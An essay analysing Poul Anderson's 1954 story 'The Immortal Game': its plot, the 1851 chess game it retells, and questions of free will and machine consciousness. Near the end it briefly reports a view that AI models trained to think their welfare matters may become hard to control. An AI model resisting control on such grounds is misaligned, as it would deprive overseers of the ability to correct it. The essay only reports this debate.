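# Poul Anderson's "The Immortal Game" (1954): chess pieces with minds of their own

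## The story and the chess game it retells

Poul Anderson's 1954 science fiction short story *The Immortal Game*, ten pages long in its first printing, has a chess piece as its hero. Rogard, King's Bishop of the realm of Cinnabar, lives through one battle against the neighbouring realm of Leukas, under rules that he obeys, resents and cannot explain. Near the end, two men looking down at the battlefield reveal in conversation that Rogard and everyone he knows are small robots on an oversized chessboard, each with its own computer. The battle follows a real game that Adolf Anderssen won against Lionel Kieseritzky in London in 1851. Chess players call it the Immortal Game, and Anderson took his title from them.

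### Publication

Anderson (1926–2001) earned a physics degree from the University of Minnesota in 1948 and had a long career writing science fiction and fantasy, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Anderson, Poul*. He won seven Hugo Awards and three Nebulas, the field's main prizes.

*The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* first ran the story in February 1954, on pages 115 to 124. The magazine's index, *Stories (by date)*, lists a story by "W. Norbert" in the same issue. This was a pen name of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose *Cybernetics* (1948) founded the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. Feedback comes up in Anderson's story too, when one of the two men compares the computers' wiring to a human nervous system.

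The story appeared in *The Best from Fantasy and Science Fiction, Fourth Series*, a Doubleday hardcover, in 1955. Author Wars' *The Immortal Game*, a bibliographic page, lists Ace paperbacks of that volume from 1960 and 1968. Later anthologies grouped the story variously with sports stories (*Run to Starlight*), stories about knights (*Cosmic Knights*) and chess murders (*Sinister Gambits*, 1991). It fits best in *Pawn to Infinity*, Fred Saberhagen's June 1982 collection of chess stories for Ace. It is also in NESFA Press' *Call Me Joe*, the first volume of Anderson's collected short works, which came out in March 2009 and as an ebook in 2016.

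### The plot

A trumpet wakes Rogard. Across a plain of red and black squares he sees armour and banners, and thinks that they must fight again. Then the word "again" frightens him, because he cannot remember an earlier war. Sir Ocher, the Knight on his left, is delighted at the prospect of a fight, but he cannot say what he was doing before the trumpet either. King Flambard stands on Rogard's right, and Queen Evyan, whom Rogard loves without saying so, stands beyond the King.

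In the story, the pawns are guardsmen and the rooks are Earls. All the pieces are bound by the Law, which is the rules of chess, but they are given no reasons for it. An invisible wall called the Barrier stops them from taking any step or striking any blow that the Law forbids.

Diomes of Leukas runs to the frontier, and Flambard sends the guardsman Carlon to face him. Leukas sends up a second soldier, pale with fear. Carlon kills him, and Rogard suspects at once that the enemy king, Mikillati, meant to lose the man. Evyan orders the guardsman Raddic to block the Leukan Bishop Asator, and Asator smashes Raddic's skull. Evyan screams that she sent him, and charges alone to the edge of the world, where her threat forces Mikillati to move. The Leukans then chase her about the field. Ocher and the old guardsman Ulfar try to help her, and Ulfar kills Asator. Rogard, who has not yet moved, can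 only strain against the Barrier and watch. Bishop Sorkas of Leukas kills Carlon and apologises to Evyan, with a smile, for driving her off.

Then Evyan calls Rogard's name and he runs, happy for the first time. She rushes past him into the enemy homeland, over the body of a guardsman who dies cursing his own king as a fool. Sorkas comes up to Rogard and says softly that Rogard may kill him if he wishes. Rogard wavers, hears Evyan call again, and charges on to kill Earl Rafaeon instead. Evyan kills the other Earl, Aracles, and Cinnabar seems to have won.

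Mikillati, though, does not look beaten, and Rogard begins to wonder what will happen after the victory, but he cannot think past it. He is suddenly sure that there were wars before this one and that "Victory is death." Sir Merkon of Leukas leaps on a guardsman close to Flambard and drives the King from his square. Queen Dolora of Leukas walks forward to where Ocher can reach her. Rogard claws at the Barrier and begs Mikillati to call her back, because the end of the war will be death for all of them, but Mikillati ignores him and smiles when Ocher, roaring with laughter, kills Dolora.

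Here the narration jumps to a laboratory. A scientist is showing a visitor his research project, a set of linked computers that play chess through robot pieces he has dressed as medieval armies. The visitor recognises the game as a famous old one and wonders aloud whether the computers might have minds. The scientist tells him not to be fantastic, then breaks off because something is happening on the board. Sorkas has taken one step, to the square beside Flambard. He bows and announces that the war is over. Flambard surrenders, and Rogard and Evyan stretch out their arms to each other across the squares. The scientist says "Checkmate," and in the story's last sentence he walks to the switchboard and turns off the computers.

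### The game of 1851

Anderssen was among the strongest players of his day. Kieseritzky gave lessons and played for a fee at the Café de la Régence in Paris. Both came to London in 1851 for an international tournament. They played the famous game outside the tournament, as one of a series of casual games for their own entertainment, according to Fischer (2017) in *50 games you should know*.

The date and place of the game are less certain than most books suggest. Kieseritzky published it in July 1851 in the chess magazine *La Régence* and dated it 21 June. The chess historian Edward Winter, in *The Immortal Game (Anderssen v Kieseritzky)*, has gathered evidence for an earlier date. A Baltic chess journal later reported that the game was played at the St George's Chess Club on the day before the tournament opened, and a port certificate shows that Kieseritzky did not land at Folkestone until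 24 May, so 26 May is the most likely date. Winter found no contemporary source for the popular version, in which the two played at Simpson's Divan on the Strand.

A player wins at chess by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Capturing pieces matters only because the side with more pieces left can usually force a win, so players guard their strongest pieces, the queen and two rooks, with some care. Anderssen gave up a bishop, then both rooks, then the queen, and checkmated with his remaining minor pieces, a bishop and two knights. Kieseritzky had lost only three pawns. Emanuel Lasker, then world champion, remarked in 1907 on how rarely a player is checkmated with all his pieces still on the board. In the story, the losing king surrenders while all his officers are still alive.

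Before the final sacrifice, one of Black's knights guards the square from which White's bishop could give mate. White moves the queen next to that square, putting the black king in check and allowing the knight to take the queen. Black has nothing better than to take, but this draws the knight away from the square it was guarding, and the bishop moves there to give mate. Ocher's moment of triumph in the story is this deflection, so Mikillati's smile is fitting.

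Experts have admired the game more for its beauty than for its accuracy. Wilhelm Steinitz, another champion, wrote in 1879 that Anderssen's attack marked the limit of ingenuity and brilliancy up to that time. Lasker, in the piece that Winter reprints, was much more critical, noting that White missed a certain win and Black later missed a certain draw. museum.am's *immortal game*, an anonymous annotated article, reports the German grandmaster Robert Hübner's view that White had at least three better moves than the celebrated eighteenth, which offers both rooks. In the laboratory scene, the visitor understands that the linked computers must "make the best possible moves", but computers that did so would hardly have reproduced this game. Anderson needed a game that people remember, and perfect play seldom produces one. A columnist in Black Gate's *Chess in Sword & Planet Fiction, Part III* (2024)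 suggests a more playful motive, that the winner's surname is nearly Anderson's own.

### How the moves become a battle

Anderson prints no chess notation in the story, but a patient reader can recover the moves because Anderson keeps saying who stands next to whom. When Rogard finally runs, he follows black squares, stops on his own side of the frontier (the line across the middle of the board), and finds Ulfar at his right hand. Only one square fits that description. Shouts also mark the checks, or direct attacks on the king. White and Black give four between them before the mate, and each time the attacker calls on the king to defend himself. When Mikillati first steps out of Evyan's line, Rogard notes with satisfaction that the king can no longer take shelter with one of his Earls. This refers to castling, a protective double move of king and rook that a player can't make once the king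 has moved.

The table shows eight moments of the story beside the corresponding chess moves. Letters name the columns from White's left to right, and numbers name the rows, starting from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An "x" means a capture, "+" means check, "#" means mate, and three dots mark a move by Black. The numbering comes from the story.

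| In the story | Move | On the chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Diomes runs two squares to the frontier | 1.e4 | White opens with the king's pawn |
| Carlon kills the frightened soldier beside Diomes | 2...exf4 | Black accepts a pawn that White has offered |
| Evyan charges to the edge of the world | 4...Qh4+ | Black's queen gives check; White's king must move |
| Ulfar kills Bishop Asator | 11...cxb5 | White loses a bishop |
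| Rogard kills Earl Rafaeon | 18...Bxg1 | White loses the first rook |
| Evyan kills Earl Aracles | 19...Qxa1+ | White loses the second rook, with check |
| Ocher kills Queen Dolora | 22...Nxf6 | White loses the queen |
| Sorkas steps to the square beside Flambard | 23.Be7# | White's bishop gives mate |

Rogard's counts of the pieces are wrong in places. After killing Rafaeon, he lists the enemy dead as "three guardsmen, a Bishop, and an Earl". The bishop and the Earl are right, but only two enemy guardsmen have died by then, one killed by Carlon on move 2 and the other by Evyan on move 17. A few paragraphs earlier, Rogard finds Cinnabar clear of Leukans "save for one soldier". He presumably means a guardsman, but Merkon has also been on Cinnabar's side of the frontier since move 9. Both errors look more like Anderson losing track of the pieces than a sign of Rogard's excitement at being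 in love, and neither affects the moves themselves.

### Anderson's order of moves

Sean M. Brooks describes another discrepancy in an essay for the blog Poul Anderson Appreciation. He played through the story on a board, recorded the moves, and compared them with the score in *The Oxford Companion to Chess*. The two differ at moves 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, but agree from move 10 to the end. Brooks checked twice, and the text of the story supports his record.

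| Moves | Standard score | Anderson's story |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 3.Bc4 Qh4+ 4.Kf1 b5 5.Bxb5 Nf6 | 3.Bc4 b5 4.Bxb5 Qh4+ 5.Kf1 Nf6 |
| 8 and 9 | 8.Nh4 Qg5 9.Nf5 c6 | 8.Nh4 c6 9.Nf5 Qg5 |

In both places the same moves come in a different order but lead to the same position, so the rest of the game is unaffected. Brooks thought it would be wrong for a writer to tamper with the record, so he hoped Anderson had used another source.

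That source has not been found. Zoë Blade's notebook, under *Anderssen-Kieseritzky London, 1851*, gives four published scores of the game, which differ from one another. Lasker's *Common Sense in Chess* has Anderson's order at moves 8 and 9, but it opens in the standard way and has Black take the two rooks in the opposite order. Tartakower and du Mont's *500 Master Games of Chess*, published two years before the story, rearranges moves 10 and 11 instead. None of the four puts the guardsman's advance, 3...b5, before the queen's check.

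The nearest match is a commentary by John Savard, reported second-hand on museum.am. It has both of Anderson's peculiarities, 3...b5 and 8...c6, which museum.am dismisses as Savard's mistakes. Two people are unlikely to have made the same two mistakes independently, so both probably drew on an older score with this order, but no printed book or magazine containing it has been found. Winter is still asking readers for variant scores from nineteenth-century publications.

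Wherever Anderson's order of moves came from, it suits the story. In the standard score, Black's queen gives check before the pawn advances and is captured. In Anderson's version, Evyan sends Raddic forward, sees him die, and only then attacks, which turns a fairly ordinary check into an act of grief and guilt.

The printed record is also uncertain about the ending. Kieseritzky's report of July 1851 gives no mate and stops at White's twentieth move, 20.Ke2, when Mikillati steps away from Evyan, still looking unbeaten. The last moves, from 20...Na6 to 23.Be7#, come from a continuation that later books attach to the game, and Winter finds no consensus about how it finished. According to an account Friedrich Amelung published in 1893, Kieseritzky probably played 20...Na6, and Anderssen then announced the rest.

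In both accounts, the queen sacrifice was never played on the board. Dolora's death, Ocher's laugh and the mate follow the version in chess books, as does the laboratory scene, which Anderson places between moves 22 and 23. The visitor in that scene, who cannot remember the year of the game, also knows it from chess books.

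## What the chessmen perceive, and how far they choose

Anderson explains how the machine works only in the laboratory scene, which fills about a page in Saberhagen and Saberhagen's *Pawn to Infinity* (1982). The visitor does most of the explaining, repeating what he has just heard to check that he understood it. Each piece's computer sits apart from its robot and steers it by a tight beam, presumably a narrow radio signal that only that robot picks up. Each side's computers are also linked to one another, forming a group mind that has to obey the rules of chess and look for the best possible moves. The scientist has them play chess to get data on how linked computers behave.

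He does not explain how a group mind settles on a move. In the battle, no single piece seems to be in charge. Flambard orders Carlon forward, and Evyan orders Raddic. Evyan tells Ocher to wait, but he later leaps out to support her without an order from anyone. At move 8, Rogard asks Ulfar to advance. When Evyan wants Ocher out of her way, he tells her he doesn't like retreating, but he does it. If this is how the pieces experience the linkage, each decision forms somewhere among them, and a different piece may announce it each time.

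### The board and the battlefield

Much of what Rogard perceives has a counterpart in the room.

| In the laboratory | What Rogard experiences |
|---|---|
| The computers come on | A trumpet wakes him |
| An oversized chessboard | A broad steppe of red and black squares |
| One glaring floodlight | A blazing sun that never moves |
| The edge of the board, with the room beyond it | Dimness, and the "frightful edge of the world" |
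| The constraint that keeps the computers to legal moves | The Barrier |
| The link between the computers of his side | Knowing Evyan's will without knowing how he knows it |
| The gap between games, with the computers off | An "abyss of darkness" before and after the war |

Some of these pairs are guesses. For instance, nobody switches the computers on in the story, so the trumpet's place in the table is inferred from the scientist switching them off at the end. Rogard also notices things, such as the hot wind, that have no obvious source in the laboratory. The visitor wonders whether the computers experience the game as something like "blood, sweat, and tears", and the wind may be part of that experience.

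The Barrier is the most interesting difference between what the chessmen perceive and what the visitor sees. Looking down, the visitor notices the robots jumping around inside their squares, waving their arms and batting at each other. The reader has already seen this from Rogard's side, as men hurling themselves against an invisible wall. The space in front of each robot is actually empty, and its own computer stops it. Anderson hints at this earlier, when Rogard strains to leave his square and "his will would not carry him". The phrase fits a machine that cannot send the command to move better than it fits a man blocked by a wall.

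Rogard's surroundings are physical, though a present-day reader may want to call them a simulation. In a simulated world they would exist only as computation, but his board is a solid object, the robots on it have weight, and the light comes from a lamp. His computer senses these things and misinterprets them, though he is right about the colours of the squares and nearly always right about who stands where. If he knew more, he could look up at his sun and recognise it as a floodlight, which would be impossible in a simulated world because there would be no lamp.

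Rogard is also wrong about where he is. He thinks he is standing on his square because he sees from his robot's position, with the far side of the field in haze, but the computer that does his thinking is elsewhere. The narrator of Daniel Dennett's essay "Where Am I?" (1978) is in much the same situation, but he knows that his brain is in a vat and controls his body by radio.

### What Rogard does not know

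Rogard does not know about the laboratory. He comes closest to sensing it when he wakes and the distances seem "somehow unreal" to him. When the visitor stoops over the board, none of the chessmen mentions seeing him.

Rogard does have suspicions about the past, and they change during the battle although he finds no new evidence. At first the word "again" frightens him, and he wonders what Carlon and Diomes did in some forgotten year to hate each other so much. Halfway through, he is convinced that there has never been anything except this war. Near the end he is just as sure that there were others before it. The last belief is true, because the scientist lets the computers play game after game. Something evidently survives from one game to the next, since Rogard wakes up knowing everyone's name, that Carlon loves laughter, and how castling works. Like some patients with amnesia, he remembers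 facts and skills but not events.

The Law puzzles Rogard in a different way. He knows it well enough to see threats a couple of moves ahead, but he can't find a reason for it. He asks himself why men should die to catch someone else's king. Better eyesight or memory wouldn't help him, because the answer isn't on the board. People invented chess, and a scientist picked it as an exercise for linked computers. If Rogard learned about the laboratory, he would know why he has to play chess, but not why the rules are what they are, which the scientist may not know either.

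### What holds him in his square

The Law leaves the pieces very little choice. It determines where each may go, allows each side one move at a time, and fixes the result of every fight, because in chess the capturing piece always wins. Earl Rafaeon lifts "a meaningless ax" when Rogard attacks him, and Bishop Asator's mace is just as useless against Ulfar, an old foot soldier.

Rogard blames the Law for keeping him at home while Evyan is in danger, but the Law is only partly responsible. A bishop can leave its starting square once a neighbouring pawn has opened its path, and Carlon does this for Rogard with Cinnabar's first move. From then on Rogard has a legal move on each of Cinnabar's turns. He stays where he is for fourteen of them because his own side keeps choosing someone else. Rogard seems half aware of this. When Ocher rides out to support Evyan, Rogard is angry because he wanted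 to go himself, but then he decides that Ocher was the better choice. Here he comes close to thinking as part of the group mind, though he experiences it only as changing his own mind.

The match with the 1851 game also limits the pieces, but Anderson imposes this limit, not the machine. The science fiction writer James Blish thought following a real game ruined the story. *James Blish On Poul Anderson* (Shackley, 2019) summarises his review, which he wrote in autumn 1953 under the name William Atheling Jr. Blish called the real game a straitjacket and complained that the plot was nothing but the sequence of moves. He thought the writer of a chess story should invent a game to serve the story. Anderson replied that the story was an allegory with a "childishly obvious" point, which Blish had missed. Blish answered that he still couldn't see the point, and that a real game is too specific to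 carry an allegory.

Anderson didn't spell out his point, at least in the part of his reply that Shackley quotes. If he meant that people also live under laws they did not make and cannot explain, then Blish's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a story about creatures with restricted choices loses little when its author's choices are restricted too. Blish had a better case against the prose, which he compared to writing done in one's sleep.

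### Sorkas's dare

At move 18, Bishop Sorkas invites Rogard to kill him. The Law allows this, since taking Sorkas (18...Bxd6) is one of Rogard's eight legal moves. Rogard thinks of smashing Sorkas's head, but then Evyan calls and he attacks Earl Rafaeon instead.

Killing Sorkas would have been a disaster. The game would have gone

18...Bxd6 19.Nxd6+ Kd8 20.Nxf7+ Ke8 21.Nd6+ Kd8 22.Qf8#

In the story's terms, Sir Merkon kills Rogard and then chases King Flambard back and forth with checks until Queen Dolora gives mate from the square where Rogard woke up that morning. Flambard's only other reply, 19...Kf8, loses even faster, to 20.Qxf7#.

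So the dare was a trap, and taking Rafaeon was not a good move either, because it allows the mate at move 23 that ends the story. Steinitz suggested in 1879 that Black should have first taken the other rook with the queen, but Evyan would have had to make that move instead of Rogard.

Many people would say that Rogard freely chose to spare Sorkas only if he could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out the argument that follows from this view. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, so nobody can do anything except what they actually do, and nobody acts freely. Rogard had eight legal moves, but those are the moves chess allows any bishop in that position. The argument is about what this particular computer could have done in the state it was in. If it was deterministic, it could only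 have gone for Rafaeon.

Anderson doesn't say whether it was. The scientist admits that his chessmen sometimes surprise him, but a complicated enough deterministic machine can do that too. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes the philosophers Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett on chess programs that use so-called random numbers. Computers generate these numbers by a fixed procedure, so a program restarted from cold would play the same series of games. The article objects that a computer with access to real quantum randomness would not repeat itself. That is true, and such randomness would give Rogard more than one possible future. But it probably wouldn't make him freer, because if a random event inside his computer had sent him at Sorkas instead, the choice would have been no more his own.

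Compatibilists think that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it. The encyclopedia's earliest example is Thomas Hobbes, for whom a person is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants. This fits Rogard's case well, because the Barrier literally stops him. By Hobbes's standard he is unfree while he strains to reach Evyan and can't move, and free at move 18, when the way is open in both directions and he goes where he wants. If freedom requires real alternatives and the computers are deterministic, Rogard is unfree in both situations.

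The computer scientist David McAllester makes a similar argument about chess programs in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). Until a program finishes calculating, it has options (the legal moves) and compares them, even though the result is already determined. In McAllester's view, free will is nothing more than having options in this sense. A reader who signed himself Homin objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it could in a sense go one way or another. But a rock doesn't compare its possible paths before taking one, whereas Rogard does, if only for a moment.

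Evyan's call is harder for a compatibilist to deal with. Older compatibilists took "he could have done otherwise" to mean "he would have done otherwise if he had wanted to". In a well-known counterexample reported in the encyclopedia, Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Offered a blond puppy and a black one, she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she couldn't want to, so she could not have done otherwise.

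Rogard is better off than Danielle at first, because he does want to kill Sorkas. Then Evyan calls and the wish disappears. Anderson writes that the call "jerked" Rogard around, which suggests force, but Rogard then sees her plan, which suggests a reason. A compatibilist can say that Rogard chose if the call gave him a reason, but if the group mind overrode him, then Cinnabar chose and he went along. The second reading seems slightly more likely. Two moves earlier, Rogard stopped at the frontier because he somehow knew that Evyan wanted it, though she had given him no reason. Even at move 18, the plan dazzles him so much that he forgets everything else, and he never works out that Sorkas was bait.

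### Whose choice it was

The philosopher Christian List's account of free will makes it more plausible that Cinnabar as a whole made the choice. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), he argues that something has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as pursuing goals, choosing between alternatives and controlling what it does. He thinks that corporations, other well-organised groups and some AI systems can pass this test. Low-level determinism doesn't matter to him, because the alternatives only need to exist at the level at which we describe the system as an agent.

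An ordinary chess computer fails List's test. One can describe it as considering moves and picking the best, but describing it as a device that turns each position into the next by a fixed rule works equally well, is at least as simple, and doesn't involve choices. Such a rule would account for Cinnabar's moves, but not for the robots waving their arms and batting at one another between moves, since no rule for playing chess calls for that. The scientist says he doesn't yet know all the characteristics of his computers, so he can't offer a simpler explanation. By List's standard, his computers therefore have a better claim to free will than an ordinary chess program does.

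Rogard's claim to choose his actions is weaker than his side's. List requires that an agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. For most of the battle, Rogard intends to go to Evyan but stays where he is. His intentions take effect only when the rest of Cinnabar agrees.

List also holds that free will doesn't require consciousness, but most people seem to disagree. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of his view, cites research from 2015 in which people attributed free will to robots only if they thought the robots were conscious. That may be why Rogard seems freer to readers, who follow his thoughts for almost the whole story, than he would to the scientist.

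### Replaying or choosing

Rogard does not think he is free. He feels chained to his square by a cruel and senseless Law, and repeatedly tells himself so. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Chess* says the robots believe they have free will but "merely enact the moves of a classic game between masters", and both claims need correcting.

The scientist built computers to look for good moves and let them play. When the visitor points out that they are reproducing a famous game, he is surprised: "Why, no. Is that a fact?" Unless someone tampered with the computers behind his back, they arrived at each move for themselves, even though the same moves had been played before. So "merely enact" seems misleading, because it suggests that somebody gave the pieces the moves in advance.

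The encyclopedia's summary does describe what Anderson did, though. He took the moves from a record of the game, which requires an enormous coincidence inside the story. An experienced chess master, commenting on McAllester's argument, recalled telling him that he usually considers two or three moves in a position. The game has 45 moves, counting both sides. If the computers had only two sensible candidates at each move and picked between them at random, they would reproduce the whole game about once in 35 trillion attempts. Searching for the best moves wouldn't improve the odds, since several moves in the 1851 game were poor. The match makes sense as Anderson's decision, and the story contains no other explanation for it.

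Rogard's plea to Mikillati to call Dolora back, at move 22, is his one attempt to step outside the war. He tells the enemy king, who is not part of his group mind, that none of them can win. He isn't asking for an advantage, though any bishop of Cinnabar would like the enemy queen to go away. Both groups of computers are trying to win, which means ending the game, and Rogard wants it to go on. This is the story's best evidence that a single computer can have a goal of its own. He has no move that would express that goal, and Mikillati couldn't have agreed to the plea, since a chess player may not take back a move.

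## Whether the computers are conscious, and what switching them off does

In the laboratory scene, the visitor asks the scientist how he knows that his computers have no minds. His reasons come out piecemeal, between the scientist's interruptions, but they add up to an argument:

1. The computers have reproduced a famous game between two people, so they must share many properties of a human brain.
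2. The robots jump around inside their squares and bat at each other, which no rule of chess requires.
3. The computers' feedback arrangement is "closely analogous to a human nervous system".
4. The computers may therefore be conscious, and the scientist can't know that they aren't.

The scientist never disputes any of the visitor's reasons. In the text that Saberhagen and Saberhagen reprint, he admits that the computers are complex, that he doesn't yet know all their characteristics, and that they sometimes surprise him. He then tells the visitor not to get fantastic, and finally says, "They're only robots." That last reply just assumes that robots can't have minds, which is the point at issue.

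On the other hand, the visitor's conclusion is very weak. Anyone can ask "How do you know?" about a thermostat, which also works by feedback, and nobody could prove that it feels nothing. The visitor's reasons matter only if they make the computers better candidates for a mind than a thermostat.

### What the famous game proves

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives about 30 as the typical number of legal moves in a position. If the computers picked legal moves at random, they would match all 45 moves of the game about once in 30^45 attempts, or roughly 3 × 10^66. The visitor would presumably have been just as impressed by some other famous game, but even with a thousand famous games to match, the odds would still be about 1 in 3 × 10^63.

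If the computers choose moves much as Anderssen and Kieseritzky did, and agree with them 90% of the time, the chance of agreeing 45 times in a row is 0.9^45, or about 0.0087. They would then play the whole game about once in 115 tries. That's unremarkable for computers that play game after game, though the visitor was lucky to arrive during this one.

A stored copy of the game would explain the match even better, but the scientist doesn't recognise the game, so he can't have knowingly stored it. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings in a chess computer's memory, and thought this was hardly cheating, since masters also play their openings from memory.

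The visitor is therefore right that the computers choose in a way that resembles human choosing, but it's a further step to say that they feel anything. A machine that chooses like a person would match the game once in 115 tries whether or not it had feelings, so the match can't show whether the computers have them.

The game can still indirectly raise the visitor's estimate of the chance that the computers have feelings. Suppose he arrives thinking that one machine in a hundred chooses moves the way people do, and that the rest play at random. He gives a machine that chooses like people a 20% chance of having feelings, and any other machine a 1% chance. His estimate for these computers is then a little over 1% before the game. Afterward he is practically certain that they choose the way people do, so his estimate rises to 20%. More famous games could not push it higher, because he assumed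 the 20% for such machines from the start. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and hardly anyone takes this as a sign that they have feelings, so 20% now looks high.

### The trouble with "best possible moves"

The visitor also says that the computers have to make the best possible moves, which is hard to reconcile with such a flawed game. Even merely strong computers would have trouble reproducing it. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that four of the 45 moves were errors.

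| How the computers choose | Chance of matching all 45 moves |
|---|---|
| At random among 30 legal moves | 1 in 3 × 10^66 |
| Agreeing with the two players 90% of the time | 1 in 115 |
| The same, but making each of the four errors only 10% of the time | about 1 in 750,000 |
| Never making an error | 0 |

In the 1907 piece that Winter reprints, Lasker suggested that the dazzling positions in casual games may come from "irresponsibility and accident". If he was right, computers that reproduced this game would need to be a little irresponsible. That would make them more like people than the scientist intended, which would support the visitor's case, but it would also mean that they weren't doing what the visitor says they have to do.

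The moves at the end look the most inspired, but they need the least explaining. From move 21, White can force mate in three moves. In *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener (1948) sketched a machine that would play through every legal move and reply for two or three moves ahead, score the resulting positions, and choose the move with the best guaranteed outcome. It would find any forced mate within that range. Shannon pointed out that a machine of this type would "readily sacrifice a queen" to give mate, as long as it could calculate to the end. So a design from around 1950 could have sacrificed Queen Dolora without the cunning that King Mikillati's smile suggests.

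White's offer of both rooks at move 18 is harder to explain this way, because mate comes on White's sixth move, counting the offer as the first. A three-move search would find the loss of the rooks but probably not the mate. Shannon estimated that even a search of that depth would take more than 16 minutes per move, at an optimistic million positions per second. He proposed that a better program should follow only the promising lines, to a depth of perhaps ten moves.

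### Feedback and nerves

The visitor's comparison with a nervous system was respectable science in 1954. Wiener described a computing machine as a bank of relays, or two-position switches, each set according to the earlier positions of others. A nerve cell is much the same. It either fires or rests, and it usually fires when enough signals from other cells reach it at nearly the same moment.

The resemblance extends to the rest of the robot. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from the same book, called the fast computing machine an ideal central nervous system for automatic control. Photoelectric cells could serve as its sense organs and motors as its muscles, and gauges could feed back what the motors had done. Rogard closely fits this description, with "electronic senses", a body that moves, and a computer that controls it.

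But much of the feedback in a human body is unfelt. Wiener's examples include the regulation of blood pressure, body temperature and blood acidity. Nerves carry many of the signals in these systems, which he compared to the thermostats and governors of a large chemical plant. If only some feedback in the nervous system comes with experience, the visitor needs to explain which kind the chessmen have, and he doesn't try.

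Wiener described a possible mechanism for learning in which a central device totals how well things are going on a scale from "pain" to "pleasure". The device encourages whatever the nervous system is doing when the total rises and discourages it when the total falls. Wiener added that we need not associate this scale with our own sensations of pleasure and pain. A mechanism like this in Rogard's computer could make him strain towards Evyan and run when she calls, whether or not he felt happy when he reached her.

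### The waving arms

The robots' gestures are probably the visitor's best evidence that the computers are conscious, because they are the only thing he notices that has nothing to do with choosing moves. They look like frustration, and we usually take such behaviour in people and animals as a sign of feeling.

There is a duller explanation for the robots' gestures that doesn't involve frustration. Shannon's program first lists the moves that each piece could make, including some that would leave its own king open to capture. It tries these out in its memory and throws away the illegal ones. If the scientist's computers work like this, and part of each trial move leaks through to the motors, the robots would lurch towards squares they could not legally enter. A passer-by would see them jumping and striking at nothing.

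The scientist doesn't offer this or any other explanation. He happily calls the medieval costumes "pure frippery", but he doesn't say that he added the gestures for show too. He could run a test by cutting Rogard's computer off from the rest of Cinnabar and letting it choose its own moves. If the bishop kept going to the queen's side when this was bad chess, that would be evidence of an individual personality, as the visitor suspects, or at least of a separate goal. It wouldn't settle whether the computer feels anything.

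### Surprise, sonnets and the problem of other minds

The scientist's remark that his chessmen surprise him concedes little about whether they are conscious. In the 1950 paper that introduced what is now called the Turing test, Alan Turing answered the claim that a machine could never surprise its makers. He said that machines surprised him often, mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. Shannon made a similar point about chess programs, whose designer could in principle work out every move they will choose but would never have the time. The scientist's surprise therefore reflects the limits of his own calculations, and a machine with no inner life could surprise him just as much.

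Turing also discussed an objection much like the scientist's. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or "grief when its valves fuse". Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that we would have to doubt other people's thinking for the same reason. He wrote that we normally avoid this problem by following "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

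Turing proposed to judge machines by the same evidence we use for people, above all conversation. He expected most people to give up Jefferson's objection if a machine could discuss its own sonnet sensibly and explain why it had compared someone to a summer's day. In Anderson's story, nobody asks the chessmen anything. Rogard talks to Ocher, Ulfar and Mikillati, but neither man in the laboratory mentions hearing a voice, so the visitor is trying to decide whether the chessmen have minds just by watching the game.

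Shannon claimed less than either side. He noted that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force us "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what we mean by the word. He again put "thinking" in quotation marks in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Shannon, 1950), published in *Scientific American* the same year. Shannon didn't discuss feelings, but the visitor moves from thinking to "blood, sweat, and tears" within a few sentences, which is the weakest step in his argument.

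Anderson's visitor talks a good deal like Wiener, so Anderson may well have read *Cybernetics*, but there is no evidence that he did, or that he drew on Shannon or Turing. Wiener's story in the same issue doesn't show a connection, since an editor put the two stories together.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) draws on several scientific theories of consciousness to list indicators, which are features that a conscious system should have if a given theory is right. They include feedback loops in perception and a shared workspace that makes information available throughout the system. Such a list would have served the visitor better than a general likeness to nerves, but it is only as good as the theories behind it. The AI company Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. It has nevertheless forbidden users from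 "sustained and needless" cruelty to them, a rule that applies only in extreme cases, according to Business Standard (October 2026), in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agrees with Anderson's scientist, arguing that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Unlike the scientist, he gives a reason for caring about the answer. TechSpot (December 2026), in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, reports his worry that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

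### What the reader already knows

The reader has spent nearly the whole story inside Rogard's head when the visitor starts to wonder about the computers. He guesses, correctly, that the individual computers may have personalities despite the linkage, that they may experience the game as an interplay of free will and necessity, and that it may bring them something like pain. Brooks, in his essay on Anderson's use of chess, also concludes that the computers must be conscious, since Rogard wakes, wonders and loves.

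This makes the scientist look foolish, although he hasn't reasoned badly from the evidence he has. Anderson has given the reader evidence that nobody in the laboratory could get. If he had told the story only from the scientist's side, a reader might reasonably have thought the visitor was sentimental about toys. We also can't learn from the story whether a real set of linked computers would have minds, because Anderson decided that these ones do.

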